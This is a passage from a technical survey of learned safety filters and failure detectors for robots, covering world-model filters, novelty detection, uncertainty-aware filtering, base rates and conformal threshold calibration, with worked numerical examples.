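For the bag of Skittles, Nakamura and colleagues collected 1,300 trajectories with a physical robot arm. In 1,000, the arm moved at random. In another 150, people used the arm to pick up the bag without spilling. In the last 150, about one in nine of the total, they picked it up and deliberately spilled sweets on the table.

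The lead author labelled the trajectories by hand, marking the first frame in each where a spill was visible. Every earlier frame counted as safe and every later one as a failure. This took about two and a half hours, or seven seconds per trajectory. It was quick because nobody had to judge when the spill had become unavoidable.

The researchers first tested the filter with a person steering the arm by remote control. When the person gripped the bag by its closed end and pulled up sharply, the filter overrode the movement and the sweets stayed inside. When the person moved the bag from side to side with the same grip, the filter only slowed the arm. It didn't intervene when the person lifted the bag by its open end.

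They then tested it on two policies that imitate recorded demonstrations. The good policy learned from 100 careful lifts. For the bad policy, people lifted the bag by its closed end 100 times, but the researchers had sealed the opening so that nothing could fall out. The policy therefore learned a dangerous grip without any sign of the danger. The table shows the results of 15 runs of each policy.

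| | Runs with a spill, no filter | Runs with a spill, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Bad policy | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Good policy | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The improvement for the bad policy is unlikely to be due to chance. Three of the four remaining spills involved a single sweet, and the fourth lost 24% of the bag. Without the filter, the same policy often spilled about 85% of the bag. The good policy dropped only one sweet in each set of runs, so the filter didn't make it less safe. But the researchers counted only runs in which the arm had gripped the bag, so the results don't show whether the filter made the arm miss the bag more often.

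The filter also prevented spills from green and purple bags of Skittles, and from a red bag on a black tablecloth, although its training data contained only red bags on a wooden table. It failed with bags of M&M's, which are stiffer and feel more like paper. For these tests the researchers replayed a recorded movement that was known to cause a spill. With one of the bags, the filter started to intervene before the spill but couldn't prevent it. The researchers suggest that the image encoder, the part of the world model that compresses the camera image, recognises the M&M's as a similar object, but that the world model then predicts that they will move like a softer bag. This weakness has led to filters that also take the world model's uncertainty into account.

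Nakamura and colleagues point out that the world model needs some unsafe data, because the filter can only prevent outcomes that the model can predict. They never varied the number of spills, so their experiments don't show how much unsafe data the model needs. They also note that the filter has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all contain errors.

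### Choosing what counts as failure at run time

The Skittles filter prevents only spills. If the robot's owner later wants to keep objects away from the edge of the table, an engineer has to label new failures and retrain the value function. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by letting the user specify the constraint with an image, such as one of chocolates lying in a part of the table where they don't belong.

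The filter calculates how similar the current compressed state is to the compressed image of the failure to avoid. The margin *l* is the negative of this similarity, so it falls as the scene resembles the failure more closely. During training, the program picks random images from the recordings and treats each as the failure to avoid. Any recorded state can therefore serve as a negative example, even if nothing went wrong in it.

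General similarity between images isn't enough, because two images can look alike for reasons unrelated to safety. Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained an extra network to make similarity depend on where the relevant objects are. In the simulated car problem, the filter labeled about 8% of the doomed states safe with this network and 48% without it. A filter trained for a single fixed obstacle mislabeled about 4%, so the more flexible filter was somewhat less accurate.

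The researchers replayed 30 movements towards various forbidden regions on a real robot arm that swept chocolates across a table. With the new filter, the chocolates came closer than the permitted distance in fewer than 2% of recorded states. Three older filters, each trained for one fixed region, often failed because many of the requested regions lay between the ones they were trained for. This comparison shows the value of flexibility, but it doesn't show that the new filter is better at handling a constraint known in advance.

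The car experiments also provide some of the missing evidence on thresholds. Agrawal and colleagues used the same trained filter with thresholds chosen for obstacle radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres. The car's closest distance to the obstacle's centre averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres respectively, so each stricter threshold kept the car about 0.1 metres farther away. But the car had no task to complete in this test, so the results don't show whether a stricter threshold would stop a robot from doing its work, as it did with the safety critic in the block simulation.

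The user can specify only some failures, because the method assumes that the constraint image resembles something in the world model's training data, and the extra network needs detailed labels of object positions. For example, an image of a broken glass would be of little use if no glass ever broke in the recordings.

### Choosing an image encoder

For the Skittles filter, Nakamura and colleagues used DINOv2, an encoder already trained on a large collection of images, and left it unchanged. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether this is the best choice by comparing several existing encoders in simulation, either leaving them unchanged or training them further along with the filter.

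The filters also differed in how they checked a proposed action. Some estimated the action's value directly from the current state, while others first used the world model to predict the next state. In one test, a simulated humanoid had to put an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl with its hand. The table shows the average number of time steps per run in which it broke this rule, which was 4.98 without a filter.

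| Encoder | Frozen, direct estimate | Trained further, direct estimate | Frozen, world model prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, one summary per image | 1.28 | 0.42 | 3.64 |
| DINOv2, separate values for every part of the image | 3.52 | 4.62 | 1.86 |
| R3M, trained on first-person videos | 1.88 | 0.44 | 8.14 |

Further training reduced violations in 16 of 18 comparisons across three tasks. It also changes the compressed states, so the existing world model no longer fits them, and the filter has to rely on direct estimates unless someone retrains the world model. R3M seems to represent danger well but predict movement poorly, since its filter did worse than no filter when it relied on the world model.

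Fewer violations don't always mean a better filter. In a task where a simulated car has to reach a goal among hazards, the unfiltered policy always succeeded but spent an average of 61 steps per run in a hazard. The filter with the fewest violations reduced this to 19 steps, but the car reached its goal in only 24% of runs. Most filters with further training were safer in this task partly because they kept the car from reaching its goal.

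Tabbara and colleagues also found that an accurate failure classifier doesn't guarantee a good filter. With further training, the detailed version of DINOv2 produced some of the best failure classifiers, but it was never the best encoder for a filter. The researchers suggest that the size of its output, about 75,000 numbers, makes the value function harder to learn. An engineer who tests only the classifier's accuracy could therefore choose the wrong encoder.

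### Learning from whole successes and failures

Some methods use the outcome of a complete attempt instead of marking the moment of failure. *LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) carries a success label back to earlier states in a recording, to train a classifier that recognises states from which the robot has already reached its goal. These states are safe in the sense that the robot can repeat what it did before.

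A state in a failed attempt may be safe too, if the robot made its mistake later. The classifier's training target is therefore

max(1 if the state belongs to a successful attempt and 0 otherwise, *γ* × the classifier's score for the next state).

With *γ* = 0.8, a state from a failed attempt gets a target of 0.8 if the robot went on to a state that the classifier scores as 1. When the robot plans its next few moves, the plan must end in a state with a high score. A separate classifier, trained on recorded violations, checks the states along the way. The requirement on the final state suits a robot that repeats one task, but it can reject a safe route that the robot has never tried.

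In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) apply whole-attempt labels to a two-armed robot that a person controls remotely. They recorded attempts by experts and novices, each limited to 30 seconds. Every moment gets a reward of +1 if the attempt succeeded and −1 if it failed, even if the first 20 seconds of a failed attempt were faultless. A network then learns to predict the discounted sum of future rewards for each state and command.

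The crude labels can still produce useful scores if the recordings include both successes and failures. A starting position common to both gets an intermediate score, while a crooked grip that appears only in failures gets a low one. With only staged failures, every moment would have the same label and the scores would be meaningless. Zhou and colleagues also lower the scores of commands unlike those in the recordings, much as Tabbara and Sibai did for unfamiliar states.

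Their system also responds differently from the Skittles filter, which replaces the person's command with the safest action at the last moment. When the score drops below a threshold, motors in the operator's controls push gently towards a better movement, and the push grows stronger as the estimated risk increases. The operator can feel the warning and resist it. The researchers report more successes and a lower workload than with ordinary remote control. But because the operator can always override the push, the system can't prevent a failure if they ignore it or react too late.

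## Failures the classifier was never shown

Staged failures include only those the experimenters thought of and those a procedure, such as flying in random directions, happened to produce. A robot at work can fail in other ways, and Xu and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on a particular set of failures may not recognise new kinds. The classifier's score may not reveal the problem, because a model that has learned only "safe" and "unsafe" can give a new hazard a very high safety score.

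### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a drone's classifier receives two measurements, the clearance ahead and the drone's tilt. In the safe recordings, the clearance averages 4 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the tilt averages 5 degrees with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. All the staged failures are collisions with walls, so the unsafe examples have clearances below about 2 metres but the same range of tilts as the safe ones. Since the tilt doesn't help to separate the classes, training gives it almost no weight. The result might be

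*s* = 2 × (clearance − 2), with *P*(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^−*s*).

If a propeller breaks in the middle of a hall and the drone tips to 60 degrees with 6 metres of clearance, the score is 8 and *P*(safe) is 0.9997. That is higher than the 0.98 for ordinary flight with 4 metres of clearance. The classifier's confidence increases with distance from its decision boundary, even for cases unlike anything in the training data.

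A *novelty detector* learns only from the safe recordings and raises an alarm when a case is too unlike them, much like the sphere around the safe data in Khan and Madden's survey. Here it could measure the distance from average safe flight in standard deviations,

*D* = √((clearance − 4)² + ((tilt − 5)/3)²),

and raise an alarm when *D* exceeds 3.

| Situation | Clearance | Tilt | *P*(safe) from the classifier | *D* from the novelty detector |
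|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flight | 4 m | 5° | 0.98 | 0 |
| Too close to a wall | 1.5 m | 5° | 0.27 (alarm) | 2.5 |
| Broken propeller | 6 m | 60° | 0.9997 | 18.4 (alarm) |
| Large empty hall | 12 m | 5° | above 0.9999 | 8 (false alarm) |

The novelty detector catches the broken propeller, but it misses the wall and raises a false alarm in the large hall. Lowering its threshold to 2 would catch the wall too. But if the two measurements are independent and normally distributed, it would also raise false alarms in 14% of ordinary moments instead of 1%. The staged collisions let the classifier recognise the wall without these extra alarms.

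### Detecting failures from successes alone

Xu and colleagues propose *FAIL-Detect*, a novelty detector for robot arms whose policies imitate human demonstrations. A network trained only on successful demonstrations gives each moment of a run a score, which should be high when the moment is unfamiliar. The researchers then use a separate set of successful runs to choose a threshold for each time step.

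One of the best scores tested uses *random network distillation*, which starts with a network whose weights are random and never change. A second network learns to reproduce the first one's outputs on the successful recordings. The two networks' outputs match on familiar inputs but tend to differ on unfamiliar ones, so the size of the difference serves as the score.

The researchers' own score, *logpZO*, comes from a network that learns to turn observations from successful runs into standard normal noise. Such noise rarely contains numbers far from zero, so if the network turns a new observation into such numbers, the observation is probably unfamiliar. The score is the sum of the squares of the network's output numbers. For example, (1, −1, 0.5) scores 2.25, and (4, −3, 2) scores 29.

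To set the thresholds, the researchers use *conformal calibration*, which chooses a threshold from held-out data so that a chosen error rate is bounded, as long as new data resemble the held-out data:

1. They split the successful runs into two groups. From the first group they calculate the average score *μ* at each time step, and a width *w* that reflects how much the scores vary at that step.
2. For each run in the second group, they find the largest value of (score − *μ*)/*w* at any time during the run.
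3. They choose a number *h* so that 95% of these largest values lie below it.
4. The threshold at each time step is *μ* + *h* × *w*.

Suppose *h* is 1.5. While the arm moves through empty space, *μ* might be 10 and *w* might be 2, which gives a threshold of 13. Successful runs differ more while the arm grasps an object, so *μ* might be 30 and *w* might be 10, which gives a threshold of 45. A score of 25 then raises an alarm in empty space but not during the grasp. A single threshold would either miss the first case or raise false alarms in the second.

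Because *h* comes from the largest deviation in each complete run, at most about 5% of new successful runs should ever raise an alarm, provided they resemble the runs used for calibration. The calculation uses no failed runs, so it gives no upper bound on how many failures the detector misses.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks, such as hanging a tool on a frame and passing a hammer between two arms. During some runs they raised a camera by 10 cm, as if someone had bumped it. They also tested the method on a physical two-armed robot, which had to fold a towel and wipe up a spill. The changes in these tests included a crumpled towel, an unfamiliar spatula on the table, and a green towel when the training data contained only white and grey ones.

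They compared their scores with two existing methods that also need no failure data. *STAC* samples 256 possible plans at each step and measures how well they agree with the previous step's plans where the two overlap in time. *PCA-kmeans* measures the distance from a new observation to the nearest of 64 cluster centres in the training data.

FAIL-Detect's balanced accuracy was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the physical robot, compared with 50% for guessing. But these averages are based on the best of several scores in each condition, and an engineer wouldn't know in advance which score would be best. logpZO was the most consistent score. It was the most accurate in 9 or 10 of 16 simulated comparisons (the paper gives both figures) and in 7 of 12 on the physical robot. STAC was the most accurate in four of the simulated comparisons and PCA-kmeans in none.

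In simulation, logpZO was also faster, taking about 0.04 seconds per step while STAC took 1.45 seconds, so the researchers did not run STAC on the physical robot. STAC also usually raised its alarms after an average successful run would have ended.

### Harmless novelty and familiar failures

Much of the novelty in the physical robot tests did not lead to failure. When Xu and colleagues calibrated the thresholds under ordinary conditions and then changed the towel or the scene, most scores became less accurate, and some flagged nearly every successful run. They suggest that some of these runs deserved an alarm because the robot moved slowly or jerkily. Recalibrating with successful runs from the new setting reduces the problem, but someone has to collect those runs each time the setting changes.

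A failure can also look familiar. Xu and colleagues observed that their scores sometimes depended mainly on simple information, such as whether the gripper was open, rather than on the images. A robot can also move smoothly and consistently without making progress, so *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) pairs STAC with a vision-language model that checks for this.

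The Skittles experiment by Nakamura and colleagues suggests a worse case, in which a novelty detector trained on their sealed-bag demonstrations would classify the dangerous grip as normal, at least until the first sweets fell out.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces *FIPER*, a method intended to reduce false alarms. It raises an alarm only if recent observations are unusual and the policy's proposed actions are uncertain. If the robot sees a towel in a new colour but the uncertainty in its policy's proposed actions stays low, FIPER does not raise an alarm.

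For the observations, FIPER uses random network distillation. For the actions, it samples many plans from the policy and measures their *entropy*, which is low when the plans fall into a few distinct groups and high when they are scattered. The more obvious measure, variance, can be misleading. Suppose a policy has to pass an obstacle and proposes eight sideways movements:

| | Proposed movements (cm) | Variance (cm²) | Entropy with 2 cm bins |
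|---|---|---|---|
| Clear choice between left and right | −10 four times, +10 four times | 100 | 1 bit |
| No clear plan | −7, −5, −3, −1, 1, 3, 5, 7 | 21 | 3 bits |

Both movements in the first row get past the obstacle, while many in the second row lead straight into it. Entropy correctly ranks the second row as more uncertain, but variance ranks the first row as more uncertain.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks. In simulation, robots sorted blocks, stacked blocks and pushed a T-shaped object into place. In the real world, an arm folded a rope into a pretzel and a mobile robot pushed a chair. The researchers also changed the conditions, for example by using blocks of other sizes. FIPER's balanced accuracy averaged 78%, compared with 69% for logpZO and 68% for STAC. Its accuracy ranged from 66% for sorting to 96% for the chair. An older method did slightly better on the two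 block tasks.

The researchers also tried raising an alarm when either score was too high. The table compares the two rules with different kinds of threshold. The last column shows the time of the first alarm, as a share of the maximum run length, in the failed runs that the detector caught.

| Rule and threshold | Failures caught | Successes without an alarm | Time of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
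| Both scores, separate threshold for each step | 91% | 65% | 30% |
| Both scores, conformal threshold for the whole run | 72% | 84% | 47% |
| Either score, separate threshold for each step | 100% | 5% | 2% |
| Either score, constant conformal threshold | 93% | 43% | 20% |

The 78% figure comes from the first row, whose threshold limits false alarms at each step but not over a whole run. If each of 20 steps had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of successful runs would contain at least one. The conformal threshold in the second row limits false alarms over a whole run, but only under familiar conditions, and it misses 28% of the failures. Römer and colleagues suggest using the "either" rule where a failure could endanger people or damage something expensive. In these tests, that rule produced false alarms in more than half of the successful runs.

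FIPER raises an alarm only when the scene is unfamiliar and the policy's actions are uncertain, so it misses dangerous movements that the policy proposes with little uncertainty. Like FAIL-Detect, it predicts whether the robot will complete its task, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how well it would detect danger.

### The case for training on failures

General-purpose robot policies make harmless novelty more common. A vision-language-action policy, such as OpenVLA, takes camera images and a written instruction, so users can give it tasks it has never attempted. A novelty detector might treat every new task as a failure. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that avoids this by learning from both successes and failures on several tasks, in the hope that failures on different tasks have something in common.

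SAFE uses the policy's internal activity just before the policy produces an action, rather than using the camera images directly. At each step, a small network turns this activity into a number between 0 and 1, and the failure score is the running total. Training pushes the total up throughout failed runs and down throughout successful ones, so a person only has to label each run as a whole.

The researchers tested SAFE with several policies on two sets of simulated tasks, and on a physical arm that attempted 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth. For each physical task they recorded 30 successes and 30 failures. They left some tasks out of training to see whether the detector would work on them. The table gives the probability that a detector scores a random failed run above a random successful one, the same measure Ahmed and colleagues used for their monitors.

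| Detector | Trained on failures | Simulation, familiar tasks | Simulation, new tasks | Physical arm, familiar tasks | Physical arm, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | yes | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Distance to stored successes and failures | yes | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| logpZO, adapted | yes | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Random network distillation, adapted | yes | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
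| Variation among ten sampled actions | no | 0.71 | 0.71 | not tested | not tested |

In simulation, SAFE's failure detection generalized well to new tasks. On the physical arm, its score fell from 0.87 to 0.64, and its lead over the distance-based detector was smaller than the variation between choices of new tasks.

The internal activity suggests why. With one of the simulated policies, failures on different tasks produced similar activity, because they usually began when the arm's movements became unstable and carried it out of the camera's view. On the physical arm, the tasks were more varied, and a plot of the activity showed no clear separation between successes and failures. Recorded failures therefore seem to help much more with a new task if the robot fails there in a similar way, so the original objection about new hazards also applies to new tasks.

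The limit on false alarms is also less reliable on new tasks. The researchers calibrated SAFE's threshold on familiar tasks, and in three of their five test settings, SAFE raised more false alarms on new tasks than the calibration was supposed to allow.

These results don't establish that detectors trained on failures beat those trained on successes alone, because the comparison isn't fair. *SAFE* used failure data even in its versions of logpZO and random network distillation, training one network on successes and another on failures and subtracting the scores. The methods that use no failures take sampled actions as input instead of internal activity, so a difference in accuracy could come from the failure data or from the input. *SAFE* also reduced STAC from 256 samples to 10 because large policies are slow. A fair test would train the same detector on the same recordings with and without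 the failures. *SAFE*, Xu and colleagues, and Römer and colleagues report no such test.

### Treating uncertain predictions as failures

A detector can only raise an alarm, and by then the robot may be unable to avoid failure. A safety filter can steer the robot away earlier, but it has to predict what each action will do, and those predictions can be wrong in situations that its training data doesn't cover. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a simulated car that has to avoid a circle and a rectangle. The world model's training data contained no recordings of the car entering the rectangle, and the model predicted that a car there would jump out and reappear in a safe place.

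Reachability analysis makes such an error more dangerous because it assumes that the robot will take the best available action. Suppose every action leads to a state with a value of −1, but the world model wrongly gives one of those states a value of +2. The calculation uses the +2, so a state from which failure is unavoidable looks safe. The error then carries back to earlier states.

Seo and colleagues prevent this by treating very uncertain predictions as failures. They train several networks to predict the next compressed state and measure how much the networks disagree. If *l* is the usual safety margin and *u* is the disagreement, the new margin is

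min(*l*, *κ* × (*ε* − *u*)),

where *ε* is the largest acceptable disagreement and *κ* is a positive constant. Let *l* be 2, *κ* be 1 and *ε* be 0.5. If *u* is 0.1, the margin is 0.4 and the state counts as safe. If *u* is 0.9, the margin is −0.4 and it counts as a failure. Reachability analysis then finds actions that avoid both the recorded failures and the places where the model can't be trusted. Kahn and colleagues' controller slowed the robot down where its networks disagreed, whereas this filter treats such places as obstacles.

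Disagreement has to depend on the current state and the action, because the predicted state can look normal. After its impossible jump, for example, the car is standing in a safe place. The researchers tested this with another simulated car whose 1,000 recorded drives never entered the forbidden area. The filter based on disagreement recognised 95% of the unsafe states, compared with 56% for one based only on whether the predicted state looked familiar.

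This was an easy test, because the forbidden area was also the area missing from the recordings. The result also depended heavily on the threshold *ε*, which the researchers had set from held-out recordings. When they raised it by 0.3, the filter recognised only 43% of the unsafe states.

The most direct evidence on combining failure data with novelty detection comes from a harder simulation, in which a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. The researchers recorded 3,000 safe and unsafe attempts and tested each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

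| Filter | Task completed safely | Failure | Neither | Policy overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Avoids recorded failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Learns from successes only, avoids the unfamiliar | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Avoids recorded failures and uncertain predictions | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

With 1,000 runs per filter, the difference between 30% and 28% could easily be due to chance, but the drop to 20% is too large for that. Each source of information seems to prevent some failures that the other doesn't. The comparison of the two middle rows is flawed because the filter that learned from successes also had fewer recordings. The best filter still failed in 20% of runs, and it intervened far more often than the others. Two methods that lowered the scores of unfamiliar actions without measuring uncertainty did worse, failing in 33% and 41% of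 runs.

Some outcomes are unpredictable even with plenty of data, and avoiding all of them would make the robot too cautious. Seo and colleagues therefore subtract the randomness that each network predicts, which leaves only the disagreement between networks. When they used a simpler measure that doesn't separate the two, failures fell slightly further, to 18%, but the arm left 28% of its runs unfinished.

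The researchers also tested the filter on a physical arm that played Jenga, where players pull blocks from a tower without making it collapse. A tower can fall in far more ways than anyone can record, and their data contained 90 failures among 720 trajectories. When they replayed 50 movements that had caused a collapse, the tower fell less often with the new filter than with one that accounted only for the recorded failures.

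### Adapting to observed errors

Networks trained on the same recordings can also make the same wrong prediction. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) simulated a car that reaches a slippery area, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as it did in the training data. The disagreement between the networks barely changed, because nothing in the image or the command looked unusual. The filter from Seo and colleagues therefore did not detect the problem, and the car hit an obstacle.

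After each step, Cao and Bansal's filter measures the world model's prediction error, which is the distance between the predicted compressed state and the one computed from the new camera image. When the filter evaluates the next action, it searches all the states within a certain radius of the new prediction and uses the lowest safety value it finds. For example, the predicted state may have a value of 0.4, well above a threshold of 0.15, but the filter overrides the action if a state within the radius has a value of 0.05.

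The radius adapts to the errors. Let *r* be the share of errors that the filter currently allows to exceed the radius. It starts at 0.2, so the radius is the 80th percentile of the errors seen so far. After each step, the filter changes it to

*r* + 0.05 × (0.2 − *m*),

where *m* is 1 if the latest error was larger than the radius and 0 if it wasn't. One large error lowers *r* from 0.2 to 0.16, so the filter moves to the 84th percentile and becomes more cautious. A small error raises *r* to 0.21, and the filter relaxes slightly. The radius also has an upper limit, which the researchers calibrate on held-out recordings, and the filter starts at that limit because it hasn't yet seen any errors. In the slippery area, the prediction error rose sharply, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away in time.

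In a second simulation, an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under ordinary conditions, the adaptive filter had the fewest failures of the methods tested. The researchers then made the world model less accurate by giving it old camera images or the wrong time-step length. Under these conditions, the filter from Seo and colleagues had the fewest failures, but it treated so many situations as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled. The adaptive filter allowed more failures but completed the task most often.

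A physical robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The researchers tested four filters by replaying recorded movements, 20 failed and 20 successful, with each filter in each of three conditions. Under ordinary conditions, all four filters prevented many of the failures. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, the adaptive filter and the one from Seo and colleagues still prevented many. When the camera images were 10 steps old, or about two thirds of a second, the adaptive filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the others. These comparisons are rough because each condition had only 20 failed movements.

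The adaptive filter can react only after a prediction has gone wrong, so it can't help if the first large error is the accident itself. It also depends on recorded failures, because its safety values come from a classifier trained on labelled successes and failures. For both arm tasks, the training data included the failures that the filter later had to prevent. If a robot meets an entirely new hazard, a large prediction error will widen the search, but the search may not find any state that the classifier classifies as unsafe.

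## Testing the classifier and setting its threshold

Before relying on a classifier, an engineer has to estimate how often it misses failures and how often it raises false alarms, and choose the score at which it should act. Recordings of staged failures help with both, but failures are far more common in those recordings than in ordinary use. A classifier that does very well on staged data can therefore still produce mostly false alarms once the robot is at work.

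### Base rates

Suppose a delivery robot's classifier detects 95% of unsafe runs and raises a false alarm in 2% of safe ones. On a test set of 1,000 staged failures and 1,000 safe runs, it raises 950 correct alarms and 20 false ones, so 98% of its alarms are real. In deployment, perhaps one run in a thousand is unsafe, so 100,000 runs would include 100 unsafe ones and 99,900 safe ones. The classifier would raise 95 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones, so only 4.5% of its alarms (95 of 2,093) would be real.

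In general, if a share *π* of runs is unsafe, the share of alarms that are real is

*π* × detection rate / (*π* × detection rate + (1 − *π*) × false-alarm rate).

| Unsafe runs | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 1% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 4.5% |

A classifier can still be useful when only 4.5% of its alarms are real, depending on what each alarm does. If an alarm only slows the robot down, 21 unnecessary slowdowns for every real danger may be acceptable, but a person called to that many false alarms will probably stop responding.

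The same problem affects monitors for software agents. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 87% of the test runs were failures, and nearly all alarms were real. One detector caught 63% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 10%. By the paper's calculation, only 25% of its alarms would be real if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did. Base rates can also change which classifier is preferable. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images. In its results, if 1% of images were AI-generated, 57% of one detector's alarms would be real but only 13% of another's, because the second has 9.4 times the false-alarm rate.

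A false-alarm rate also needs a unit, because 2% per image means far more false alarms than 2% per run. Agia counts by run. An alarm at any time during a failed run is a detection, and a successful run counts as correct only if it contains no alarm.

### Correcting a score for the base rate

A classifier trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples also gives scores that are too high for deployment. The correction uses odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. By Bayes' rule,

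odds that an image is unsafe = prior odds × (how common such images are in unsafe cases / how common they are in safe cases).

Only the prior odds depend on how common failures are, so the engineer can replace them:

corrected odds = classifier's odds × (prior odds in deployment / prior odds in training).

If the classifier returns a probability of 0.9 that an image is unsafe, its odds are 9. The prior odds are 1 in training and 1/999 in deployment, so the corrected odds are 9/999 and the corrected probability is 0.9%. A score of 0.999 becomes only 50%. If the engineer reweighted or resampled the training data, the prior odds in training are the odds after that change. The correction makes the scores usable as probabilities, provided they were accurate probabilities for the training data. It doesn't change the order of the scores, so it doesn't make the classifier better at telling unsafe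 images from safe ones.

Correcting the prior odds also assumes that staged and natural failures look alike. Suppose a wall fills the camera's view in 90% of staged failures and 10% of safe images, so seeing one multiplies the odds of danger by 9. If most natural failures involve people stepping into the robot's path, a wall might fill the view in only 5% of them. The correct factor would then be 0.5, and the corrected odds would be 18 times too high. For an image with a person at its edge, the odds might instead be too low, and no single change to the prior odds could fix both errors.

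### How many staged failures a test needs

Suppose the classifier has a true miss rate *m*, and the engineer tests it on *n* independent staged failures. The probability that it detects all of them is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *m* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *m* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Staged failures, all detected | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
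|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single miss in 300 tests raises the upper bound on the miss rate from 1.0% to about 1.6%. The uncertainty is much larger when there are very few failures to test on. Ahmed and colleagues' best monitor for the stove task caught 8 of 11 failures on a physical robot, so its true miss rate could have been anywhere from about 6% to 61%.

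The bound applies only to the kinds of failure the engineer staged. If all 300 tests were collisions with walls, they provide no evidence about glass doors or pedestrians. If the engineer divides the 300 tests equally among six types of failure, each type has only 50, and its bound is about 6%.

Counting individual images doesn't get round this limit. Suppose an engineer records 60 crashes and tests the classifier on the last five images of each. That makes 300 unsafe images, but if the classifier recognises a door in one image, it will almost certainly recognise the same door a tenth of a second later. With *k* images per crash and a correlation *ρ* between the classifier's errors on images of the same crash, the images are worth roughly

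(number of images) / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent tests. If *ρ* is 0.9, the 300 images are worth 300 / 4.6 = 65, hardly more than the number of crashes. For the same reason, all the images from one trajectory should go either into the training data or into the test data. Otherwise the test partly measures whether the classifier remembers that door.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

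A lower threshold catches more failures but raises more false alarms, so the right choice depends on what each error costs. Suppose a missed failure costs $1,000 in repairs, a false alarm costs $1 in lost time, and every correct alarm prevents the failure at negligible cost. The table compares three thresholds over 100,000 runs, of which 100 are unsafe.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Missed failures | False alarms | Total cost |
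|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 10% | 1 | 9,990 | $10,990 |
| Medium | 95% | 2% | 5 | 1,998 | $6,998 |
| High | 80% | 0.2% | 20 | 200 | $20,200 |

The medium threshold is the cheapest. The low one would be cheapest if a miss cost $5,000, and the high one if a miss cost $100. The base rate of failures matters as much as the costs. If half the runs in the test set were failures, the low threshold would be cheapest even at $1,000 per miss.

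If the scores are accurate probabilities, the engineer can calculate the threshold directly. An alarm is worthwhile when the probability of failure times the loss from a miss exceeds the probability of safety times the loss from a false alarm. Here a miss is a thousand times worse than a false alarm, so an alarm is worthwhile when the odds of failure exceed 1/1,000. Failures are also a thousand times rarer than safe runs. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, the threshold for its uncorrected scores is therefore almost exactly 0.5, because the two factors cancel.

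Real alarms don't always prevent the failure, and responding to them has a cost. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) calculates whether the benefits of robot-arm monitors outweigh their costs. One monitor raises an alarm when the simulated arm has barely moved for some time, and the robot then abandons the attempt and starts again. The researchers assigned a cost of 1 to each reset and 0.1 to a typical successful attempt.

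In one setting, 13.7% of attempts failed by running into a limit of 220 steps. The monitor caught 88% of these failures, at step 133 on average, which saved 0.079 resets per failure, counting the ones it missed. Each false alarm cost 1.24 resets, because the robot had to repeat an attempt that would have succeeded. The monitor therefore breaks even at a false-alarm rate of

(0.137 / 0.863) × 0.079 / 1.24 = 1.0%.

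Even if a classifier recognised every failure at the first step, acting on its alarms would save resets only if its false-alarm rate were below about 3%. This classifier's rate was 7.25%, so acting on its alarms took 0.08 more resets per completed task than ignoring them.

The researchers chose these costs rather than measuring them on a real robot. The failures were also all harmless timeouts, and stopping the arm early would have saved much more if it had been breaking things. But the example shows why an engineer should calculate the tolerable false-alarm rate before choosing a conventional target such as 5%.

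The attempts were also variations on only ten basic tasks, so they were not independent. Allowing for this widened the 95% interval for the number of extra resets from 0.03–0.14 to 0.02–0.28.

### Conformal calibration

Costs are hard to state if a failure could injure someone. An engineer may prefer to choose an acceptable miss rate *ε* and find the threshold that achieves it. FAIL-Detect's conformal thresholds come from successful runs and limit false alarms, but as Agia notes, guaranteeing detection also requires data from failed runs. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, describe how to calibrate a warning system on unsafe examples. Leaving aside tied scores, the method amounts to this:

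1. Set aside *n* unsafe examples that played no part in training, at most one from each trajectory.
2. Let the classifier give each one a danger score, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Calculate *ε* × (*n* + 1) and round it down to a whole number *k*.
4. Use the *k*-th lowest score as the threshold, and raise an alarm whenever a new case scores at least that much.

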